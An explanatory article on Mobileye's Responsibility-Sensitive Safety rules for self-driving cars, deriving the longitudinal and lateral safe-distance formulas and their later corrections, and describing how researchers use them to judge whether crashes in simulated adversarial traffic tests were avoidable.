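# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: its rules for safe driving distances and their use in checking simulated traffic scenarios

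## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is and why simulated tests use it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for how much room a self-driving car must leave, both longitudinally (along the lane) and laterally (across it), and how it must respond once it no longer has that room. The rules start from the case of one car following another, where the follower needs a large enough gap to stop in time if the leader brakes hard. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published the rules in 2017. Researchers have since used the same distance formulas to judge whether a crash in a computer-generated traffic test could have been avoided.

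Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), both can brake equally hard, and the follower needs one second to react. If both brake as hard as they can, their braking distances are equal, so the follower needs a gap of at least the 20 metres it covers before its brakes come on. The gap must be larger if the leader has better brakes, and larger still if the follower speeds up during that second. Human drivers use the "two-second rule", which Mobileye describes as a way to keep a safe distance without working out speeds, reaction time and braking capability. A computer can calculate the distance from those values. In RSS, the delay before braking is called the response time, and the safe distance is the smallest gap from which the required response prevents a collision, provided the leader brakes no harder than the model assumes.

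*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), introduced the RSS rules. Amnon Shashua, also Mobileye's chief executive, presented them to the industry in Seoul that October. Intel, then Mobileye's owner, announced a formula to ensure that a self-driving car does not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". A month later, in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) described a more modest purpose, saying that he and his co-authors had meant the model to prompt discussion among industry groups, car makers and regulators. The original paper does leave regulators to set the values of the model's parameters. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry standard has since built on RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response.

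### Never causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety partly because, they argued, no feasible amount of test driving could prove a car safe enough. The other reason was that a car in traffic cannot always choose an absolutely safe action, meaning one that no accident can follow at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has no such action because any of its neighbours could swerve into it and it has nowhere to go. Forbidding self-driving cars from getting into that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot", they write, because every highway with more than two lanes leads to it.

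Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relies on the fact that usually one driver is responsible for a crash. If a car on the left suddenly drives into a car that was keeping to its lane, few people would blame the car that was hit. The aim is therefore that a self-driving car never causes a crash, though it may be involved in one. Whether this aim is good enough depends on how "causing" is defined. A car that obeys the rules is free of responsibility by definition, but no proof can establish that a judge or an injured passenger would agree.

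The authors changed their justification for that definition. In the December 2017 version, they formalise the common sense of human judgement and explicitly not blame according to the law. In their example, a car runs a red light while the self-driving car has a green one. The other driver has broken the law, but if the self-driving car had time to stop, common sense requires it to brake, and under RSS it shares responsibility if it did not.

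The October 2018 version instead presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the law under which people claim compensation for harm done by others. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt someone else. No statute defines reasonable care in metres, but a machine needs a specific distance. The formula for following distance is the same in both versions, but the claim made for it changed. RSS remains Mobileye's interpretation of the duty, and a court or legislature could set a different distance.

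The later version sets three goals for such an interpretation:

- **Soundness.** It should agree with how people understand the duty of care.
- **Usefulness.** It should allow a car to drive with some agility. One could read "careful" to mean that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust at all, but a car driving that way would block traffic in most cities.
- **Efficient verification.** It should be possible to prove that a car complies, without tracing every consequence of every action into the distant future. Otherwise a harmless-looking move now might lead to a crash of the car's own making much later.

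The first two goals, soundness and usefulness, conflict, as the authors had already noted in 2017. A model is sound but useless if it always holds the self-driving car responsible, and useful but unsound if it never does. Only verification can be settled by mathematics alone, because soundness depends on what people actually think and usefulness depends on what traffic is actually like.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety had four rules in December 2017 and five by October 2018. The five can be stated briefly in words: do not hit the car in front; do not cut in recklessly; treat right of way as something others give, not something to take; be cautious where visibility is limited; and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The fifth rule can override traffic law. For example, if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must veer across a lane line to miss it, as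 long as the next lane is clear.

The 2018 version also distinguishes functional safety from nominal safety, which is the kind the rules cover. Functional safety is about whether hardware and software work as intended, so a failed processor or a bug that freezes the brake controller is a functional problem. Nominal safety is about whether the car's decisions are safe when everything works. For example, a car has a nominal problem if it merges into too small a gap while all its sensors and computers are working. The car industry already had requirements for functional safety, but nobody had designed them for roads where other agents react to what the car does.

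RSS is part of nominal safety. It applies to the driving policy (also called the planner), which decides what the vehicle does next, and does not cover perception. If the sensors miss a lorry, the car can still hit it even when the driving policy follows every rule based on the data it has.

### Manufacturing dangerous traffic

A driving policy has to be tested in dangerous situations, which are rare in ordinary traffic. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason simulation has become central to validation. Dangerous situations are also rare in recorded drives. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that cuts in at a short gap ahead of the car under test.

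So researchers create such events in simulators. The driving system under test controls one car, the ego vehicle, while a program called a scenario generator controls some or all of the other road users. Some generators alter recorded drives, and others fill in templates based on traffic rules. Many control an adversarial vehicle, which is meant to create difficult situations for the ego vehicle, and that vehicle often learns by trial and error which manoeuvres earn a reward.

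A test generator rewarded only for crashes will find crashes, but they may not be useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using a method that searches for a system's most likely failures. Two simulated cars approached a crosswalk one behind the other while two pedestrians tried to cross from opposite sides. The generator controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the cars' sensors. A failure meant that the lead car and a pedestrian, or the two cars, came within half a metre of each other. In all 25 failures the search returned, the lead car had stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved up against it.

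An engineer learns nothing about the car from that. Corso and colleagues tried RSS as one remedy, in a simpler set-up with one car and one pedestrian. A crash now earned the full reward only if the car had responded improperly, by the RSS rules, for more than a chosen fraction of the run. They trained one generator with this condition and another without it, and sampled 1,000 runs from each. Without the condition, the car was not at fault in the most common crashes. With it, the car had behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. In one, sensor noise led the car to drive straight on as a pedestrian stepped out in front of it, a weakness that engineers can fix.

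This was an early use of RSS to evaluate tests rather than to guide the car's driving. However, it was used to determine fault, which is not quite the same as whether a crash was avoidable. A car can break a rule in the last second before a crash that braking or steering could no longer prevent.

### Executable motion and avoidable collisions

Papers on scenario generation use "physical feasibility" or "physical plausibility" for two different properties. One is executable motion, which a real vehicle could perform given its tyres, engine and steering. The other is an avoidable collision, which some permitted braking or steering could have prevented. A simulated car that jumps three metres sideways in a tenth of a second does not have executable motion, even if the ego vehicle has a hundred metres in which to stop. A lorry that pulls out of a side road five metres ahead of a car travelling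 at 20 metres per second does have executable motion, but the car cannot stop in time because it needs 25 metres even when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared.

Many checks look only at how a generated vehicle moves. In *Apollo World* (2026), a vehicle counts as kinematically consistent if its speed, longitudinal acceleration and lateral acceleration each stay below the 99th percentile of recorded driving. The "physical plausibility" layer of *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly sets limits on tyre friction, acceleration, lateral speed and lateral jerk (how abruptly the sideways acceleration changes). For one kind of manoeuvre, the share of trajectories within the jerk limit fell from 98.3 per cent in the training data to 76.6 per cent in the generated traffic. These checks are useful for assessing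 a generator, but a vehicle could pass all of them and still leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a collision.

Whether a crash was avoidable depends on the options the ego vehicle had. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) applies a rough test to the last two seconds before impact. It labels a crash avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the ego vehicle had at least five metres of room to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres, where v is its speed and a is braking of 6.5 metres per second squared. That distance is about 57 metres at 60 miles per hour and about 37 metres at 48 miles per hour.

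When the ego vehicle drove at up to 60 miles per hour under the simulator's standard controller, the test classed only 24 to 40 per cent of crashes as avoidable, depending on which of the three generators was used. Lowering the target speed by one fifth raised the figure to about 80 per cent for two generators but left the third at 31 per cent. Ghazal and colleagues call their thresholds heuristic and the label weak evidence. This seems right, since the formula allows no time to react and the vehicle cannot always reach five metres of free space. Even so, a simple count of crashes at the higher speed would have consisted mostly of cases that, by their test, provide little information about the driving system.

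Xiao and colleagues measured both properties for several generators and found that smoother motion did not necessarily make crashes more avoidable. To test avoidability, they replayed each crash with the adversarial vehicle's path unchanged and had a model of a careful and competent driver, taken from a United Nations regulation, control the ego vehicle. This driver avoided only 7.3 per cent of the crashes from a generator named STRIVE, whose adversarial vehicles exceeded the limits on acceleration or jerk in 36 per cent of time steps. It avoided 21 per cent of the crashes from another generator, Bezier-CAT, even though that generator's vehicles exceeded the limits in 73 per cent of time steps. When Xiao and colleagues used RSS instead as a cross-check, the avoidable shares were 6.1 per cent for STRIVE and 15 per cent for Bezier-CAT. Both references only brake, so all four avoidable shares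 may leave out crashes that steering could have prevented.

Zeng and colleagues define how a vehicle may move separately from whether a scenario is valid. Bounds on acceleration, turning, speed and curvature limit the vehicle's motion. A scenario is valid only if the ego vehicle has a legitimate response once the attack is observable.

RSS is attractive for simulated tests because its distances need only positions, speeds and a few assumed limits. The same is true of an older measure, time to collision, which is the time until two road users touch if their present speeds stay the same. With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second, it is three seconds. (The average "time-to-collision" of 18.31 seconds in *Teach-to-Crash* is instead the time from the start of a run to the crash.) If one car follows another five metres behind, both at 20 metres per second, time to collision predicts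 no crash because the gap is not closing. But if the leader brakes hard, the follower, with its one-second delay, will hit it. The RSS distance accounts for this danger because it includes how hard the leader might brake.

Used as a test of avoidability, the plain RSS distance would class some avoidable crashes as unavoidable. It allows for a delayed response and moderate braking, so a car that brakes at once and with full force could still stop within some gaps that are unsafe under RSS. A filter built on this distance would discard the near-crashes that testers most want to keep, so Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recalculate the distances in *ScenePilot* with no response time and the strongest possible braking.

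## The safe distance to a vehicle ahead or oncoming

Under RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the longitudinal distance to a car ahead safe if the follower would avoid a collision even if the leader braked at any rate up to an assumed maximum. The follower may accelerate during its response time, at up to an assumed maximum rate. It then brakes until it stops, at no less than an assumed minimum rate, which may be lower than the leader's maximum.

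A computer has to check only the worst case of this emergency, which combines full acceleration and the gentlest permitted braking by the follower with the hardest braking by the leader. A follower that accelerates less or brakes harder is never further along the road than in this case, and a leader that brakes more gently is never further back. A gap that is large enough for the worst case is therefore large enough for every milder combination.

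### Deriving the formula

Let v₁ be the follower's speed and v₂ the leader's, ρ the response time, a the greatest acceleration during that time, b₁ the follower's minimum braking and b₂ the leader's maximum braking. The derivation uses two distance formulas. A car that starts at speed v and accelerates at a for a time t covers vt + ½at². A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v covers v²/(2b) before it stops.

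During the response time, then, the follower covers v₁ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v₁ + aρ. It brakes from that higher speed and needs a further (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) to stop. The leader has been braking since the start and covers v₂²/(2b₂). This counts in the follower's favour, because the leader's rear bumper comes to rest that much further down the road. The safe distance is what the follower covers minus what the leader covers:

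d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

If the leader is much faster the result can be negative, and RSS then sets the safe distance to zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the follower may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. In half a second the follower covers 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 m/s. It then needs 87.8 metres to stop. The leader stops in 39.1 metres, so the safe distance is 12.9 + 87.8 − 39.1 = 61.6 metres.

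The acceleration adds only 0.4 metres during the response time itself, but the follower then has to brake from 26.5 m/s rather than 25 m/s, which adds another 9.7 metres. Without any acceleration, the safe distance would be 51.6 metres. The effect grows quickly with the response time. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software library, gives the example of two cars at 50 km/h with a two-second response time. Allowing for acceleration of about 4 m/s² raises the safe distance there from 40 metres to about 80.

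Intel considered dropping the assumption that a car speeds up towards the one in front in cases where the car's computer is not planning to do so. It kept the assumption because a car can gain speed unintentionally, for example downhill, and because, if regulators adopted the RSS distances, a car would have to keep them whatever it planned to do. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) replaces the constant full acceleration with any upper limit on how hard the car's controller would accelerate during the response time. The closer this limit is to the controller's real behaviour, the shorter the distance, and the guarantee still holds as long as the controller never exceeds the limit. This resolves Intel's concern about unintended acceleration only if the limit also covers hills and other unplanned causes.

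The first version of the RSS paper had an error in the response-time term. It assumed that the follower travelled at its final speed, v₁ + aρ, for the whole response time, which overstates the safe distance by ½aρ² and so errs on the side of caution. Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe pointed this out on LinkedIn, and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) works through the corrected derivation. The excess is 0.4 metres in the example above, but 7 metres with a two-second response time and acceleration of 3.5 m/s².

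Braun also simulated two cars that start exactly the safe distance apart. They stopped at the same spot, so the formula leaves no margin. Braun suggests measuring from bumper to bumper and adding a fixed tolerance, which lawmakers could set. The first version of the paper instead added the average length of the two vehicles. For a 20-metre lorry behind a 4-metre car, that average is 12 metres. Braun notes that measuring this from the lorry's rear axle would put the starting point in the middle of the lorry.

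### Weak brakes behind, strong brakes ahead

Most of the 61.6 metres comes from the difference between the two braking rates. If the follower also brakes at 8 m/s², its braking distance halves to 43.9 metres and the safe distance falls to 17.7 metres. The choice of braking rates therefore affects the safe distance far more than the half-second of response time does. Intel took the rates of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb in German driving schools.

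The leader's braking rate is high because the follower cannot know how hard the leader will brake, or how good its brakes and tyres are. The rate is still a limit on reasonable behaviour, not necessarily a physical limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold a driver responsible for exceeding it in a dangerous situation. Some leaders will stop faster than any brakes allow. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a leader that hits a large boulder that has just fallen onto the road. If the leader stopped instantly, the last term of the formula would be zero and the follower in the example would need 100.7 metres.

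Sources explain the follower's low braking rate, b₁, in two ways. For Koopman and colleagues, it is the least braking that the follower is capable of, because its brakes may be wet, worn or overheated and its tyres may be cold. The worst case is then a car with poor brakes behind one with excellent brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, defines b₁ as the hardest braking that is still comfortable and b₂ as the leader's emergency braking. The follower should be able to respond to the leader's emergency braking without having to brake that hard itself.

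The two readings of b₁ use the same formula but give different distances for a car with very good brakes. If b₁ describes equipment, the car's maker can raise it to 8 m/s² and let the car follow at 17.7 metres. If b₁ describes comfort, the car has to keep 61.6 metres however good its brakes are, and hold the extra braking in reserve. The definition allows either reading, since it only requires the follower to actually brake at b₁ or more.

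### How the distances compare with the two-second rule

The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, Britain's official guidance, tells drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds to the vehicle in front on high-speed roads, which is 50 metres at 25 m/s. The RSS distance of 61.6 metres corresponds to about 2.5 seconds, and the 17.7 metres with strong brakes to about 0.7 seconds. A 50-metre gap is therefore too short by the first set of RSS values and almost three times as long as necessary by the strong-brakes set.

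The comparison also changes with speed. These distances are for two cars at equal speeds, with the same response time, acceleration and leader's braking as before.

| Speed of both cars | RSS, follower brakes at 4 m/s² | RSS, follower brakes at 8 m/s² | Two-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 15.7 m | 7.4 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 43.2 m | 14.3 m | 40 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 61.6 m | 17.7 m | 50 m |
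| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 83.2 m | 21.1 m | 60 m |

The two-second gap grows in proportion to speed, while braking distances grow with the square of speed. When the follower has weaker brakes, the difference between the two vehicles' braking distances also grows with the square of speed. If the follower brakes at 4 m/s², the RSS distance exceeds the two-second gap above about 63 km/h. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the squared terms almost cancel, and the RSS distance is shorter than the two-second gap at every speed in the table.

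The Highway Code at least doubles the gap on wet roads, to 100 metres at 25 m/s, and on ice the gap may have to be up to ten times greater. RSS has no separate rule for rain, but its braking rates can change with the road surface. Halving the follower's rate from 4 to 2 m/s² and the leader's from 8 to 4 m/s² raises the RSS distance from 61.6 to 110 metres, close to the Code's figure. But if both cars brake at 8 m/s² in the dry and 4 m/s² in the wet, the distance only rises from 17.7 to 22.5 metres, because the leader also takes longer to stop.

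The Code also gives stricter advice, which is never to get closer than the overall stopping distance. This ignores the distance the leader travels while braking. For the weakly braking follower, the stopping distance is 100.7 metres, the same gap it would need to avoid hitting a leader that stopped instantly.

### Oncoming vehicles

A car coming the other way uses up the gap, so the formula for oncoming traffic has no subtraction. Each car covers some distance while it responds and some more while it brakes, and the safe distance is the sum. Let v₁ now be the speed of the car in its proper lane and v₂ the speed of the car on the wrong side, perhaps because it is overtaking, with both speeds counted as positive. Both braking rates are now minimums, the least that each car must do:

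d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) + v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b₂)

Both cars have to brake, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give them different minimum braking rates. The car on the wrong side created the danger, so it is reasonable to expect it to brake harder. Intel suggests 3 m/s² for the car in its proper lane and 4 m/s² for the other.

If both cars travel at 25 m/s, with these braking rates and the same response time and acceleration as before, each covers 12.9 metres before it brakes. The car in its proper lane then needs 117.0 metres to stop and the other needs 87.8, so the safe distance is 230.6 metres. At their initial closing speed of 50 m/s, the cars would cover that distance in about 4.6 seconds. If both had to brake at 4 m/s², 201.3 metres would be enough. The lower rate adds about 29 metres to the clear road an overtaking driver needs, because the rules do not let that driver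 count on the oncoming car to brake harder than 3 m/s².

When two cars drive towards each other, the gap between them shrinks until both have stopped. If the initial gap has room for both stopping distances, they cannot collide on the way. When both cars drive in the same direction, they could collide before stopping even if their calculated stopping positions don't overlap.

### A collision midway through braking

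The same-direction formula compares the two cars' stopping points. Koopman and colleagues found that a follower with better brakes than the leader can hit the leader before stopping, even when the follower's calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. Their work was part of an Intel-supported project to check RSS from outside and improve it. Deriving the distance from the stopping points had confirmed the original formula, and they found the problem only when they modelled a whole table of distances and analysed the braking with a simulation tool.

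In the simplest example, the response time is zero. The follower travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the leader travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The follower needs 30²/16 = 56.25 metres to stop and the leader needs 20²/8 = 50 metres, so the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. The table below shows how the gap changes when it starts at that distance and at twice that distance. A negative number means that the follower would have to be partly inside the leader or beyond it.

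| Time | Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Gap, starting from 6.25 m | Gap, starting from 12.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 1 s | 22 m/s | 16 m/s | −1.75 m | 4.5 m |
| 2.5 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | −6.25 m | 0 m |
| 3.75 s | 0 m/s | 5 m/s | −3.1 m | 3.1 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m | 6.25 m |

Starting 6.25 metres behind, the follower hits the leader after about 0.7 seconds, while it is still 7 m/s faster. By the formula, the cars end up bumper to bumper, but only because the calculation lets one pass through the other. The follower closes in until the speeds match at 2.5 seconds, after which the leader pulls away. In those 2.5 seconds the follower gains 12.5 metres on the leader, so it needs a starting gap of 12.5 metres.

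The original proof assumes that the follower brakes more weakly than the leader, and it is correct in that case. Once the follower is faster than the leader, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap may therefore widen at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking. It is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing the stopping points is enough. This argument fails if the follower brakes harder than the leader, because the follower can then be faster at first and slower later.

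Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula by adding up how much the gap shrinks until the speeds match:

d = (v₁ − v₂)ρ + ½(a + b₂)ρ² + [v₁ − v₂ + (a + b₂)ρ]²/(2(b₁ − b₂))

The first two terms give the gap lost during the response time, when the follower may be accelerating and the leader is already braking. The expression in square brackets is how much faster the follower is when it starts to brake. Dividing its square by twice the difference in braking rates gives the further gap lost before the speeds are equal. With no response time, the example reduces to 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. Koopman and colleagues use the new expression when the follower has the better brakes and is faster at the end of the response time, and they then take the larger of the old and new distances. Otherwise they keep the original formula.

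The original formula can also give too short a distance when both cars are travelling at the same speed. Koopman and colleagues calculated distances for cars at 25 m/s, including a case where the follower can brake at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) or more and the leader at no more than 0.3 g. The follower again has a response time of half a second, during which it may accelerate at up to 0.3 g. Because the follower can stop so much sooner than the leader, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero. The corrected distance is 1.4 metres, because the follower still gains on the leader before its own brakes take effect.

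How far the original formula falls short depends on how different the two cars' stopping times are. If T₁ and T₂ are the times that the follower and the leader take to stop, counted from when the follower starts braking, the shortfall is b₁b₂(T₂ − T₁)²/(2(b₁ − b₂)). In the 30 and 20 m/s example the times are 3.75 and 5 seconds, and the shortfall is 6.25 metres. If that follower also has a response time of 0.5 seconds and may accelerate at 3 m/s², the stopping times move closer together, to about 3.9 and 4.5 seconds. The original formula then gives 27.4 metres and the corrected one 28.7, a difference of only 1.3 metres. (This comparison assumes the follower really does stop first.)

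### When the correction applies

Sidorenko and colleagues confirmed that the original distances can be too short, but showed that the correction by Koopman and colleagues had left out a third condition, that the follower must also come to rest no later than the leader. In their example, the follower starts at 15 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s² for two seconds, behind a leader that brakes from 18 m/s. The formula from Koopman and colleagues gives 38.2 metres, although 32.2 metres are enough.

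Braking rates of 6 m/s² for the follower and 4 m/s² for the leader reproduce both numbers and show the mistake. After the two seconds, the follower is travelling at 21 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s. The leader then takes 2.5 seconds to stop and the follower takes 3.5, so the follower keeps closing in until it stops, and only the stopping points matter. The corrected formula instead uses the moment when the speeds are equal, which the equations put 5.5 seconds after the follower starts to brake, when both cars would be reversing at 12 m/s. Since the new distance is never shorter than the old one when the follower has the better brakes, taking the larger of the two always picks the wrong one in cases like this.

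This second error makes the follower keep too much distance, which wastes road space but causes no crash. The corrected formula applies if the follower has the better brakes, is at least as fast as the leader when it begins to brake, and stops no later than the leader. Otherwise the original formula is right. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) divides the cases in much the same way in its model of how cars follow each other. In that model, a follower that has better brakes but stops later than the leader is closest to it either at the start or once both have stopped.

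The case of a crash midway through braking was described in print before RSS existed. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) sought to quantify the duty in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not clearly define how large it is. The paper assumes that an automated car reacts instantly, and sorts the possibilities by where the follower would stop. If the follower would stop short of where the leader began to brake, there is no collision. If it would stop level with the leader's stopping point or beyond it, a collision is certain.

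Between those two points, the outcome depends on the motion. A collision occurs only if the follower is faster, has the better brakes, stops first and starts no more than (v₁ − v₂)²/(2(b₁ − b₂)) behind. This is the corrected formula with a response time of zero. With a gap of 10 metres, the follower from the 30 and 20 m/s example would need 56.25 metres to stop, which is 3.75 metres short of the leader's stopping point, but it would crash before then because 10 metres is less than 12.5. Rizaldi and colleagues had a computer check every step of the proof, and Rizaldi and Immler (2026), the current edition of the proof files, also covers a follower that needs time to react.

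The original formula fails only when the follower's braking rate is set higher than the leader's, so a car that uses Intel's values of 4 m/s² for itself and 8 m/s² for the leader is unaffected. This is true even if the vehicle ahead is a lorry with poor brakes, because braking more gently than assumed never puts the leader further back. Hasuo reads b₁, the follower's rate, as comfortable braking, and there would rarely be a reason to set that higher than the leader's rate. If b₁ instead stands for what the car's brakes can achieve, a higher value is an obvious choice. The follower's rate can also be higher in the physics-limit distance of Ruan and colleagues, which uses each vehicle's strongest braking.

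*VLM-CASE* (2026), which adapts a car's safety margins to the conditions around it, still uses the uncorrected formula. It assumes the follower brakes as hard as the road surface and its own brakes allow, then compares the two cars' stopping points as in the original. On a dry road, the follower's braking rate could easily exceed the rate entered for the leader. The method adds extra distance when visibility is poor, but that margin shrinks to zero in perfect visibility, so it cannot be relied on to make up the shortfall.

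## Lateral distance, the required response and responsibility for a crash

Two cars in adjacent motorway lanes can safely drive side by side, with no longitudinal gap, as long as neither moves far sideways. A car can also safely follow another in the same lane, with no lateral gap between them, if it stays far enough back. Cars collide only if they are too close in both directions. RSS therefore needs a lateral safe distance as well as a longitudinal one, and a rule for combining the two.

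### Measuring sideways movement

A car can keep its longitudinal speed at exactly zero by standing still, but every car wanders a little within its lane as it drives. A rule that required a moving car to keep its lateral speed at exactly zero would therefore be impossible to obey.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure lateral speed with a tolerance, μ. They take a point on the car and find the first later moment when it is μ/2 to the left or right of its present position. If the point returns to its present position before then, or never moves that far, its lateral speed counts as zero. Otherwise, its lateral speed is μ/2 divided by the time it took to move that far.

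With μ at 10 centimetres, a car that drifts 3 centimetres to the left and returns has a lateral speed of zero. A car that drifts 5 centimetres in half a second without returning has a lateral speed of 0.1 metres per second. The definition depends on where the car goes next, which someone judging a recorded crash can see in the recording but a computer on the road has to estimate.

### The lateral formula

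The lateral safe distance is based on the worst that both cars could reasonably do. During the response time, they accelerate towards each other at the greatest permitted lateral rate, a. They then brake laterally, by steering rather than with the brake pedal, at the minimum rate, b, until neither is moving sideways. The distance is safe if the cars end up at least μ apart, which leaves each car room to wander by μ/2.

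Let u₁ and u₂ be the cars' lateral speeds, each counted as positive if the car is moving towards the other, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be their response times. The formula has the same form as the one for oncoming vehicles, with μ added:

d = μ + u₁ρ₁ + ½aρ₁² + (u₁ + aρ₁)²/(2b) + u₂ρ₂ + ½aρ₂² + (u₂ + aρ₂)²/(2b)

If the terms after μ add up to a negative number, RSS replaces their sum with zero. The formula slightly overestimates the safe distance when a car is moving away from the other. The car keeps drifting away while it brakes laterally, but squaring its speed removes the minus sign, so the formula counts that drift as movement towards the other car. For a car moving away at 0.5 m/s with a one-second response time, the values below give a safe distance about 11 centimetres longer than necessary.

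Intel suggests a lateral acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s², lateral braking of at least 0.8 m/s² and a μ of 10 centimetres. The response time is one second for the ego vehicle and two seconds for other cars, because they might have human drivers. If neither car is moving sideways, the ego vehicle could stray 12.5 centimetres and the other car 50, so the safe distance, including μ, is 72.5 centimetres.

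Intel derived these values from the width of a lane. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side. If a car with a two-second response time could stray further than that, the rules would treat ordinary driving in the next lane as a lateral conflict. If the acceleration and braking limits had been equal, both would have had to stay below about 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would have taken almost eight seconds. Intel therefore allowed more braking than acceleration.

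Now suppose that the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and both cars are 2 metres wide and centred, so that there are 1.5 metres between their sides. The ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane and keeps straight. The car in the left-hand lane starts to move right, accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s². After 1.2 seconds it has moved only 14 centimetres, but its lateral speed is 0.24 m/s. The gap has shrunk to 1.36 metres, while the safe distance has grown to the same figure:

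0.10 (μ) + 0.125 (ego vehicle) + 0.88 (other car, responding) + 0.255 (other car, braking) = 1.36 metres

From then on the lateral distance is unsafe, although the other car is still 61 centimetres inside its own lane. Most of the increase comes from the two-second response time. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s needs a lateral distance of 3.85 metres, which is more than the width of the lane.

### When both distances are unsafe

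RSS calls a situation dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both unsafe. If the other car is 100 metres ahead when it changes lanes, the lateral distance becomes unsafe, but nobody needs to react because the longitudinal distance is still safe. The required response depends on which distance was still safe just before the situation became dangerous.

This is because RSS makes each safe distance large enough to prevent a collision if the cars start the matching response as soon as the distance becomes unsafe. If the longitudinal distance became unsafe last, the follower still has just enough room to stop, so it must brake. If the lateral distance became unsafe last, the cars still have just enough room to stop moving sideways, so they must do that. The distance that became unsafe earlier may by now be far too short for its matching response to prevent a collision.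 When two cars are side by side, for example, the longitudinal distance is zero, and braking might not get one clear of the other in time.

The same lane change can lead to either case. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. With Intel's longitudinal values, which include a one-second response time and acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 65.8 metres. If the other car changes lanes 70 metres ahead, the lateral distance becomes unsafe first and the situation is not yet dangerous. It becomes dangerous if the other car later slows down and the longitudinal distance also becomes unsafe, and the ego vehicle must then brake. If the other car changes lanes only 25 metres ahead, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe. The situation becomes dangerous when the lateral distance also becomes unsafe, and the car changing lanes must then stop moving sideways.

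*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still states the rule in this form, but requires only the longitudinal response if both distances become unsafe at the same moment. The December 2017 version of the original paper requires both responses in that case, because it checks separately whether each distance was safe beforehand.

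The 2017 version of the paper called the last moment before a situation becomes dangerous the "blame time". The October 2018 version renames it the "Danger Threshold time", though the old term still appears in some definitions and captions. The new name is more accurate because no one may have broken a rule by then. Responsibility depends on what each driver does from that moment on.

### The proper response

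The proper response begins at the danger threshold and lasts until one of the distances is safe again or the cars have stopped. It limits what each car may do and leaves the rest to the driving policy.

In the longitudinal case, the cars must do what the distance formulas assume. A follower must brake at the minimum rate or harder once its response time is over, and so must both cars when they are driving towards each other. The car in front must not brake harder than the assumed maximum.

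In the lateral case, each car may steer either way during its response time, within the limit on lateral acceleration. After that, a car moving towards the other must brake laterally at the minimum rate or harder until its lateral speed is zero. It may then only keep straight or move away. A car that was keeping straight all along already complies.

A car may have to respond to several others at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the response relative to the road, for instance as braking along the lane, because instructions to move away from particular cars could contradict each other. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* describes how its software library applies the rules in this way. The library checks the ego vehicle against each road user separately, then takes the strictest limit found for movement to the left, to the right and along the lane.

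RSS switches abruptly from requiring no response to requiring a full one, which is one reason Xiao and colleagues used it only as a cross-check. Their main reference model increases its braking gradually as the risk rises, which they consider closer to how drivers behave.

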